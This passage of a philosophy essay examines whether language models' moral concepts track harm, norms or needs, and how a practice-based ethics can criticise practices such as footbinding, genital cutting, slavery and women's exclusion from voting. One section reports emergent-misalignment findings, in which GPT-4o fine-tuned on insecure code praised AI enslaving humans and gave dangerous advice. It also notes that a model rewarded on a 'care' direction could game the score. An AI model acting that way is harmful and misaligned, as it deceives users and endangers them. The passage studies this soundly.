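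There is better evidence that the directions extend to new cases. They also worked on short stories about moral dilemmas, scoring the moral text above its neutral counterpart in more than 90% of pairs on average. We should expect this if the model's categories are projectible. But Claude wrote both the stories and the sentences, so the directions may partly reflect how Claude writes about morality.

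### Whether the foundations form the predicted groups

Moral foundations theory also predicts that the foundations fall into two groups. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity hold communities together. If models learned this structure from human writing, directions in the same group should resemble each other more than directions in different groups, but neither study found this.

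In 12 of the 14 models that Yu and colleagues studied, fairness was closer to authority than to care. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14, while sanctity was separate from the other foundations in 12. The team suggests that both stages of training reward compliance and so draw fairness, loyalty and authority together. But fairness was already closer to authority in six of the seven base models, and it is not obvious how predicting web text rewards compliance. Perhaps people discuss all three in the language of rules, courts and offices.

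Reblitz-Richardson gives the cosine for every pair of foundations at a middle layer of the smallest model. Pairs within the theory's groups average 0.265, almost the same as the 0.260 average for pairs across them. However, the study's statistical test could not have confirmed the theory. Six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the predicted division had a one in ten chance of fitting best by luck.

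The studies got different results for sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson finds that it most often clusters with care, while the other team finds it isolated in most of its models. Since the studies used different sentences and methods, we can't tell whether the models themselves differ.

Yu and colleagues cite research by Mohammad Atari and others which found that the two missing groups are not stable across human societies either, so their absence does not show that the models misrepresent human morality. Yu and colleagues also argue that separate directions support the view that morality has several foundations over the view that all moral judgment is about harm. This seems too strong. A model could separate betrayal scenarios from contamination scenarios by their subject matter, even if people condemned both because they thought somebody would be harmed.

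Reblitz-Richardson also used a program to group the moral sentences by their representations, without giving it the foundation each sentence belonged to. The groups barely matched the foundations, scoring at most 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Researchers can therefore find the foundations in a model if they look for them, but the model's representations of moral text differ mainly in other ways.

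### When training in one kind of misconduct spreads

Other evidence comes from how models behave after further training. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure computer code without warning them. The examples contained nothing else objectionable. Yet when asked about unrelated matters, the model sometimes praised the enslavement of humans by AI or gave dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

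In the same year, Edward Turner and colleagues produced a similar effect by training models on bad medical advice. One explanation is that the models had already learned a category that includes deceiving users, giving harmful advice and praising tyranny. Training them on one of these behaviors then made the others more likely. This would be good evidence that the category is more than a list of condemned acts, because the models extended it to behavior that was not in the new training data.

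However, the category might be the behaviour of a certain type of character rather than wrongness. Researchers at OpenAI found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active after such training, and that had previously responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering the model with this feature could increase or reduce the misconduct. A model trained on many novels may have learned that people who cheat their customers also tend to have cruel opinions, as readers expect of a villain. Or the category might be whatever the developers had trained the model not to do, in which case the new examples partly reversed that training.

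Researchers could separate these explanations by training one model on answers that harmlessly break a convention, such as by using the wrong form of address, and another on advice that harms people but that its society approves of. If the first kind of training led to broader misconduct, the category would seem to track rules, whereas if only the second did, it would seem to track harm.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

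All 14 models represent loyalty and authority as similar. This agreement does not by itself show that the two are similar in reality, or even in human morality, or that any capable learner would discover the similarity.

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* supports this kind of reasoning. An abstraction is a summary that leaves out detail but keeps what is useful for prediction. The temperature of a gas, for example, helps us predict what a thermometer will read without describing each molecule. According to the hypothesis, the world is structured so that some summaries are useful to almost any learner, and very different learners will therefore arrive at the same ones. If goodness were such an abstraction, a network could learn it from human writing much as it learns about temperature. But someone can accept the hypothesis for hunger and health, which people everywhere care about, and doubt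 that it applies to goodness, which may depend on human instincts and history.

The *convergent abstraction hypothesis*, from May 2026, instead attributes agreement to similarities between the learners. Learners with similar designs, tasks and data tend to form similar concepts, and a different sort of learner might not form those concepts at all. Suppose 14 pupils all give the same wrong date for a battle because they used the same misprinted textbook, so that their agreement is evidence about the book rather than the battle. The 14 language models are in a similar position, because they all learned to predict human writing and the researchers tested them on the same scenarios. On this view, some concepts may still reflect the world, but agreement between similar learners cannot show which ones.

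*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) surveys findings that networks trained separately on text, images and recordings of brain activity arrange concepts in similar ways. In one study, people and two AI models made 4.7 million judgments about which object in a set was the odd one out, and the resulting arrangements of 1,854 objects were very similar. Ramidi and Scharp argue that such results do not show that the models have found a fundamental level of reality, because all the data come from human conditions on Earth.

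This worry is greater for moral concepts than for concepts of objects. A photograph of an apple depends partly on the apple, whereas writing about wrongness may depend only on what people think and do. Even if every possible learner classified an act as wrong, it would not follow that the act was wrong.

A concept can also become useful for prediction because influential people or organisations use it. Islamic banks, for example, avoid charging interest because they regard it as forbidden. Instead of lending money for a house, such a bank may buy the house and sell it to the customer at a higher price, paid in instalments. Anyone who wants to predict these contracts needs the concept of forbidden interest, whatever they think of interest themselves. If the banks gave up the rule, the concept would no longer help to predict what they do.

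To a learner, a social kind would be a real regularity that improves predictions, but the learner couldn't tell from the predictions alone that people's use of the concept was producing it. A network could need the concept "wrong" because people's use of that concept produces the regularity the network is predicting.

### Cases that could separate the possibilities

Better evidence would come from cases where condemnation, norms and human needs imply different answers about whether an act is wrong. The table shows how strongly a network should classify four acts as wrong, depending on what its concept tracks.

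| Act | What people call wrong | Norms in force | Human needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting a duel, among politicians in 1804 | High, since many condemned it | Low | High |
| Refusing a duel, among politicians in 1804 | Low | High | Low |
| Binding a girl's feet, where everyone approves | Low | Low | High |
| An eldest son getting a haircut the day after his father's death, in Bhubaneswar | High | High | Low, if it hurts nobody |

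The table has no column for acts that are wrong regardless of what anyone thinks, because people who believe there are such acts disagree about which ones they are. On Boyd's theory, the last column would be the relevant one.

A present-day network cannot provide a clean test, because its training text includes modern writers who condemn foot-binding. Researchers would need to train networks of the same design on text from different societies and periods. If the concept changed with the text, it would seem to track practices. If a network classified foot-binding as wrong even when trained only on text by people who approved of it, that would support the explanation based on needs. Old text would also be unaffected by language models, but it comes mostly from people who could write and whose papers survived. A network trained on slave-owners' letters might learn what the owners thought without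 learning much about the norms that enslaved people followed among themselves.

The closest existing comparison is between the Chinese and Western models in the study by Yu and colleagues. Instruction training reduced the effectiveness of steering by a factor of about two to four in the Chinese Qwen models, but increased it in the smaller Llama model and in Mistral, both from Western developers. This difference could equally reflect different moral cultures or the companies' training methods. The scenarios and Reddit posts were also in English, so the study does not show what a network would learn from another society's writing alone.

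Another test would compare how well a concept predicts behaviour with how well it predicts welfare. Researchers could collect customs whose effects on health are known and measure how strongly a network represents each as wrong. They could then check whether these scores predict illness among customs that people condemned equally. If the scores predicted punishment but not illness, the concept would be tracking norms. Neither of the two studies of moral foundations ran this test. The first measured questionnaire answers, and the second measured how well probes sorted sentences.

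Researchers could use the distinction between moral and conventional rules to compare a network with existing human results. In Kelly and colleagues' study, participants were much more willing to accept spanking a pupil when it was permitted, but permission had much less effect on their acceptance of pulling hair. Researchers could give a network the prohibited and permitted versions of each story and measure its scores along a direction for "wrong". If the network tracks people's judgments, permission should lower the score much more for spanking than for pulling hair. If permission made no difference to either, the network would fit Turiel's account of harm better than the participants did. Yu and colleagues used Turiel's distinction to choose their control scenarios but did not report testing whether permission changed the models' verdicts.

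A network's concept may also match ours in ordinary cases and differ in unusual ones. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues changed a photograph of a panda by adding a pattern too faint for people to notice, and an image classifier then labelled it a gibbon. Researchers could test a moral concept similarly by having a program search for the text that scores highest along the direction for care, then asking people to judge the results. Descriptions of great kindness would suggest that the concept resembles ours even in extreme cases, while nonsense or cruelty would suggest that the resemblance was superficial.

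The existing studies apply much weaker pressure. The steering in the 14 models was deliberately mild. Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to representations and found that disrupting the probes took less than half as much noise in one model as in another, but most of this gap disappeared after an adjustment for the size of the numbers in each model's representations. Random noise is easier to withstand than a deliberate search for failures, and neither study reports such a search. Rewarding a new model for scoring highly along a direction for care would turn its training into such a search. The model might learn to produce whatever raised the score, including text that no person would call caring.

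## Whether an account based on practices can criticise them

In August 1832 the British House of Commons received a petition from Mary Smith, a wealthy woman from Yorkshire, who asked for the right to vote. Henry Hunt, who presented it, warned that some of his fellow members might find it funny. Parliament had just passed a Reform Act that gave new voting rights only to "male persons". A neural network trained on that year's newspapers would probably have learned that voting was for men, which was an accurate description of the norms in force.

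If being wrong just means breaking a norm in force at the time, the exclusion was not wrong, and Smith was mistaken to object to it, whatever reasons she gave. By 1928, when British women got the vote on the same terms as men, the norms had changed, so her claim would have become true without anyone discovering anything. Every other successful reformer would also have begun by saying something false.

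We can apply our present norms to 1832, as Epstein applies present conditions to Genghis Khan, but a member of Parliament in 1832 could equally have applied his norms to us. To say that Smith was right, and not just that later generations agreed with her, we need a standard by which some norms in force are better than others.

The theory of rules in equilibrium gives critics a starting point. Risjord quotes Guala's remark that an institution which solves a problem with several equilibria usually has an alternative, and so is "potentially open to critique and reform". Klassen (2016), in *Social Constructionism and the Possibility of Emancipation*, describes a similar strategy among philosophers who want to change social categories, who try to show that a category people take to be natural or inevitable is neither. This would have answered anyone who told Smith that nature had settled the matter.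 But it doesn't show that a practice is wrong, since unobjectionable practices such as driving on the left are not inevitable either.

### Contradictions within a practice

Smith argued from norms that Parliament already accepted. She paid taxes, so she ought to have a share in choosing a representative. The law could punish her, even with death, so she ought to have a voice in making it. And a woman could inherit the Crown, the highest office in the state. Philosophers call this *internal critique* because it holds people to norms they already profess. Its advantage is that opponents cannot reject the premises as foreign.

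But those norms limited what the argument could support. Smith asked for the vote only for unmarried women who met the property qualification. Under the law of the time, most of a wife's property passed to her husband, so the argument from taxes did little for married women, and it did nothing for anyone too poor to qualify.

Parliament could also have removed the contradictions by exempting women from tax and barring them from the throne. An inconsistency shows that something should change, but not what. A more thorough exclusion also leaves fewer contradictions for a critic to find. In a country where women owned nothing, paid no taxes and could inherit no office, Smith would have had much less to say.

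### Failing at a function

A critic can also ask whether a practice achieves its purpose. If elections are supposed to make governments respond to the people they govern, then excluding half of those people should make elections less effective. There is some evidence that it did. The economist Grant Miller reported in 2008 that child mortality fell by 8 to 15% in American states after women there gained the vote, as politicians spent more on public health.

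A practice can fail this standard even if its norms are consistent. But many people in 1832 thought elections existed to represent property, and excluding most women did not obviously interfere with that. A critic must therefore defend her account of what elections are for before she can use it to criticise the exclusion.

Some functions are also bad. Plantation slavery existed to extract labour at low cost, and overseers and patrols often made it effective. If we could criticise a practice only for failing at its function, we would have to criticise inefficient plantations more than efficient ones.

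### Beliefs that keep a practice going

In 1820 the philosopher James Mill wrote that almost all women could be left out of elections because their fathers' or husbands' interests included their own. That was false, because a husband could legally take his wife's earnings, so their interests could conflict. If people support a practice because of a false belief, correcting the belief removes their reason for supporting it.

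Haslanger's *ideology critique* includes correcting such beliefs, but it has to do more, because a practice can make the beliefs that support it true, as at Ruth's bank. If schools teach politics only to boys, women may well know less about politics. Someone who cites this as a reason to exclude them may have his facts right, but he mistakenly treats an effect of the exclusion as a reason for it.

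Klassen examines a case of Haslanger's that is harder for a critic. Girls in a seventh-grade class think that crop-tops are cute and that girls who don't wear them are dorks. Among these girls, being cute may largely consist in dressing like the popular girls, so what they say may be true. A parent who dislikes the ranking has to say what is wrong with ranking girls this way, because she cannot refute it by finding a false belief.

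A slave-owner might likewise admit that the people he owns suffer and are as intelligent as he is, but keep them enslaved because he wants their labour. He has no false belief to correct, except perhaps the belief that keeping them enslaved is permissible.

Haslanger takes the task of theorists of oppression to be explaining how an injustice works, and she does not claim that explaining an ideology proves it unjust. In a passage that Barnes quotes, she says of these theorists that "it is usually pretty clear to everyone that an injustice has occurred". This approach is reasonable where people agree about the injustice, but in 1832 few members of Parliament did. Smith needed an argument that it was an injustice, and explaining how it persisted would not have provided one.

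### A custom that harms everyone

Sometimes people would all prefer to be rid of a practice but none of them can afford to abandon it alone. Suppose that families arrange marriages for their children, and that a harmful custom affects whom they will accept. When two families meet, they get these payoffs:

| | Other family keeps the custom | Other family abandons it |
|---|---|---|
| **Family keeps the custom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
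| **Family abandons it** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria. Let p be the share of other families who have abandoned the custom, and suppose that families meet at random. A family that abandons it can expect 3p, and a family that keeps it can expect 1 − p. Abandoning pays more when

3p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/4.

| Share of others who have abandoned the custom | Payoff from abandoning | Payoff from keeping |
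|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 100% | 3 | 0 |

A lone opponent of the custom is therefore right, even though the society's current norms favour it. Everyone would get more of what they want without the custom, although she would lose out if she alone gave it up. We can reach this conclusion without any standard from outside the society.

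The game also shows how people might escape the custom. If 20% of families abandon it together, they will be tempted to return, since keeping it still has the higher payoff. But suppose a campaign convinces people that the custom does more damage than they had thought, so that matching on it is worth only 0.5. Abandoning it now has the higher payoff once more than one-seventh of families (about 14%) have done so. The same 20% get 0.6 by abandoning the custom and would get 0.4 by keeping it, so they have no reason to go back, and others have a reason to join them.

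### Footbinding and genital cutting

In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, Mackie (1996) argues that footbinding in China ended this way. For centuries, families broke and bound the feet of young girls, who then spent years in pain and could barely walk as adults. Even parents who opposed the custom followed it because they thought their daughters could not otherwise marry well. The government's edicts of 1665 and 1847 had no effect.

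From 1874, opponents of footbinding formed societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet, which addressed both sides of the marriage market at once. The societies also told people that nobody else in the world bound girls' feet, and explained the advantages of natural feet. According to the figures Mackie cites, 99% of females in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, had bound feet in 1889, 94% in 1899 and none in 1919. The game would lead us to expect such a sudden change after centuries of stability.

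Other evidence suggests that work mattered more than marriage, at least in the countryside. Mackie himself reports that the anthropologist Hill Gates interviewed women who almost never remembered hearing propaganda against footbinding. Gates thought the custom declined because factory textiles undercut those girls made at home. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018), in *Economic correlates of footbinding*, analysed interviews with more than 7,000 elderly women from 12 inland provinces. Women who had done handicraft work as girls, particularly for sale or wages, were more likely to have had their feet bound. Knowing of a government ban made no detectable difference.

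Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips also cite earlier research which found that bound feet did not improve most women's chances of marrying, or of marrying into a richer household, in the early twentieth century. This alone does not refute Mackie, because a mistaken belief about marriage could sustain the custom as well as a true one. But the belief outlasted the custom, which suggests that something else was sustaining the custom. Few of the women came from the educated elite, however, and the pledge societies may have had more influence in the cities.

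Mackie predicted that pledges would also help end female genital cutting in Africa. He later reported that villages in Senegal had invented the same technique without knowing of his article, and that it had spread. Development agencies used the idea in programmes where families who have decided to stop cutting announce it together in public.

*Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* (Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, 2015) tested whether cutting fits such a model. Unlike the simple game, its version also counts the harm to a daughter when her family cuts her but fails to find a match. If a successful marriage is worth 3 and the harm of cutting is 2, then families that match on cutting get 1 and families that match on not cutting get 3, as before. But a mismatched family that cuts now gets −2, so a family does better by abandoning cutting once more than one-sixth of the others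 have. In either version, nearly all families in an intermarrying group should end up cutting, or nearly none.

The team studied about 2,300 girls starting primary school in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Parents might not say truthfully whether their daughters had been cut, so the researchers had the girls' feet photographed. Families there put henna on a young girl's feet only when she is cut, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. Doctors also asked the girls whether they had been "purified", the local word for cutting.

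Only one community had a cutting rate of 100%. Rates in the others were spread between the extremes, with no gap between communities that cut and those that did not. Efferson and colleagues considered whether each community might contain two separate marriage markets, one for each practice. To check, they gave 2,260 adults a test of automatic associations with cut and uncut girls. Two markets with opposite norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but there was only one.

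They accept that marriage prospects can matter, because some families in every community said they would refuse a match over cutting. But they conclude that families in the area are not all caught in one trap. Vogt points out in a University of Zurich summary that a public declaration might therefore attract only families already willing to stop.

Myers, Gurmu and colleagues (2025), in *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia*, report similar results from another country. Only 6.3% of 5,163 adults said they wanted cutting for a daughter or daughter-in-law, although it had once been a condition of marriage there. Support ranged from 1.4% to 12.1% across nine neighbouring areas, and it clustered among people who chatted with, respected or borrowed money from one another. Cutting is illegal in Ethiopia, so some people may have hidden their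 views. A 2016 survey that used indirect questions found 22% support, which is still far below the near-universal support that a trap would require.

If these researchers are right, the argument from a better equilibrium often fails where critics most want to use it. Families who value cutting for religious reasons, or because they think it makes girls feminine, may be getting what they want. In the model, a girl's pain is also treated as a loss to her family, who make the choice. A critic who wants to count the girl's own interests separately needs a principle that the model does not contain.

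### When one group gains

Suppose now that each meeting is between a member of a dominant group and a member of a subordinate group. The custom pays the dominant member 4 and the subordinate member 1:

| | Subordinate member keeps the custom | Subordinate member abandons it |
|---|---|---|
| **Dominant member keeps the custom** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Dominant member abandons it** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both matching outcomes are still equilibria. But the dominant group would now get 1 less per meeting if the custom ended, so ending it would no longer make everyone better off. Equilibrium theory can explain why each arrangement would last, but it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

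A critic might object to the custom because the payoffs add up to 6 without it and 5 with it. This objection assumes that one person's gain can make up for another's loss, an assumption that is not part of equilibrium theory. Adding up payoffs is also an unreliable way to condemn oppression, because if the dominant group's payoff under the custom were 6, the total would be 7 and the same reasoning would favour keeping the custom.

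The theory can still show the subordinate group how to win. Dominant members do better by giving up the custom once the share p of the subordinate group who refuse to follow it exceeds four-sevenths, because 3p is then greater than 4(1 − p). But someone could use the same calculation to work out how many people to intimidate to break a strike.

Mackie thinks footbinding itself began in a game of this sort. It helped an emperor make sure that his many consorts' children were his own, but it harmed the consorts. The custom left both sides worse off only after it had spread to ordinary couples. Genital cutting may also benefit some people in the communities that practise it. According to *A Spatial Analysis of the Prevalence of Female Genital Mutilation/Cutting*, research in Senegambia suggests that cutting shows other circumcised women that a girl has learned to respect authority. Older women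 might lose some of that respect if cutting ended.

Slavery is the clearest case, because owners gained a great deal from it. If a reform must leave nobody worse off, the owners have to be paid. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, the government set aside £20 million to compensate owners and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. Someone who judges reforms only by whether they leave anyone worse off than before has no objection to this. To object, she has to say that the owners were never entitled to what they lost.

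Guala distinguishes two senses of "normative". In the first, behaviour is normative if a community expects it and punishes people who deviate. In the second, it is normative if something like a promise or a pact makes it mandatory and the punishment legitimate. He holds that the rules of apartheid were normative only in the first sense. Equilibrium theory describes normativity in the first sense, but the critic of slavery needs something closer to the second.

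### Learning from crises

The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi looks for standards for criticising practices in the way they break down. In *Critique of Forms of Life*, she treats ways of living, such as the modern family or a market economy, as attempts to solve problems. People can judge a way of living by how well it copes when those attempts fail. In an example from Hegel, a market society expects everyone to earn a living by working, but its economy regularly leaves some people without work. Telling them to follow the norm does not help, because the society has made that impossible. People have to change both the economy and their idea of what it is to support oneself.

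This differs from internal critique because the norms change along with the practice. Britain's government claimed to rest on the consent of the governed, yet by 1913 it was imprisoning women who demanded the vote and force-feeding those who went on hunger strike. Giving more women the vote applied the idea of consent more consistently and also changed it, since a husband could no longer consent on behalf of his wife. For Jaeggi, such a change is progress if people learn from it, meaning that they solve a problem they could not solve before and become better able to deal with later ones.

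A crisis can also end in repression. After Nat Turner led a revolt of enslaved people in Virginia in 1831, the state banned Black people, enslaved or free, from preaching or holding meetings. The owners had a problem and found a way to reduce it. Jaeggi can say that they blocked learning, because the law stopped people from raising the problem that had caused the revolt. That seems right, but it assumes that the society had to solve the enslaved people's problem, when the owners thought the problem was the revolt.

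Philip Kitcher's *The Ethical Project* (2011) gives a more general account of which problems count. Kitcher suggests that our distant ancestors began to make moral rules because their sympathy for one another was too limited to prevent constant conflict. In his view, moral progress means dealing better with such failures of sympathy, and moral truths are the claims that people come to accept through this progress and keep accepting as it continues. One of his examples is John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker who campaigned against slavery. On Kitcher's account, Woolman responded to the suffering of people whom slave-owners ignored. He did not have to perceive a moral fact that the slave-owners had missed.

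On this view Smith could be right in 1832, when hardly anyone agreed with her, because she was complaining about a failure that later changes corrected. For disputed cases, Kitcher proposes asking what people would agree to in a discussion that included everyone affected, relied on no factual errors, and required each person to take account of what the others wanted.

Kitcher's standard can condemn slavery even where owners gain from it, since the owners could not defend it in such a discussion. But moral rules have also helped rulers keep order and groups compete with their neighbours. Someone could accept Kitcher's history and still ask why we should improve how morality serves the function he emphasises, rather than these others. The earliest rules probably protected only members of a small band, so the history alone does not show that everyone's complaints count.

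### Reforming marriage

Same-sex marriage raises the same question of who decides what a practice is for. Guala's distinction between a type of institution and its local versions lets him say that two men can marry even if every earlier version of marriage required a man and a woman. On his view, the type consists of the coordination problems that marriage solves. For example, a couple must decide who will earn money and who will look after the children, and each must be able to rely on the other. Two women raising a child face these problems too.

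Hédoin explains that the distinction matters to reform because, if past versions of marriage determined what marriage is, nobody could change it without replacing it with something else.

But Hédoin also points out that someone has to identify the functions. A social scientist may link marriage to one set of coordination problems, but it is unclear why another could not link it to a different set. In *What Is Marriage?* (2012), Sherif Girgis, Ryan Anderson and Robert George argue that marriage is a union that only a man and a woman can form, of a kind that is naturally completed by having children. If people settle the matter by collectively accepting one account, then what marriage is depends on acceptance, which Guala denies.

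Guala could reply that some accounts predict more than others. If same-sex couples pool their money, share childcare and recover from disputes much as other couples do, grouping them together is useful to anyone who studies families. A researcher who cares only about fertility might group them differently. Neither grouping would establish what the law should allow.

Even a correct account of the type would show only that same-sex marriage is marriage. Forced marriage and child marriage also belong to the type if they solve the same coordination problems, but they are still wrong. Guala's argument therefore removes an objection to reform, but reformers still have to argue that excluding same-sex couples is unfair.

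### A slave society that passes every test

The strongest case for a standard beyond all practices comes from imagining a slave society that meets its own standards. The slave owners profess no belief in equality, so slavery contradicts none of their norms. It reliably provides the labour they want, and abolition would make them poorer. They have no false beliefs about the people they own, and they prevent revolts so effectively that there has never been a crisis. Owning people there still seems wrong. If it is, it is wrong for some reason other than failing by the practice's own standards.

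The example also raises doubts about using the other standards to criticise real societies. Slave owners in the American South were often hypocritical and misinformed, but these faults do not seem to be the main things wrong with slavery. A critic who could mention only them would leave out what the owners did to the people they enslaved.

The best answer is that this description leaves out most of the society's people. Enslaved people also expect things of one another, make promises and resent betrayal. They object to what the owners do, even if fear keeps them silent. Kitcher can say that their objections are among the problems that moral rules exist to solve, whether or not an owner hears them. The critic then sides with people inside the society and does not need a standard independent of everyone's needs and complaints.

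Defenders of this answer can add that believing in an outside standard would not give the critic a better method. She would still have to find out what slavery does to people, look for errors in the owners' reasoning and listen to the people they enslaved. Slave-owners could also claim that an outside standard supported them, and many did so by quoting the Bible.

This is a good account of how people criticise slavery, but it relies on the principle that everyone's complaints count. In the imagined society, the owners reject that principle and no norm in force supports it. If the principle binds them anyway, it has authority over people who have never accepted it and gain nothing by accepting it. A robust realist will say that she meant this standard all along. A defender of practices can reply that the principle comes from our own practice of settling conflicts, and that we apply it to the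 owners as we apply "war criminal" to Genghis Khan. But then the owners may ask why our practice should have authority over theirs. Kitcher's history can explain how we came to care about the people they enslaved without showing that the owners are wrong not to care.
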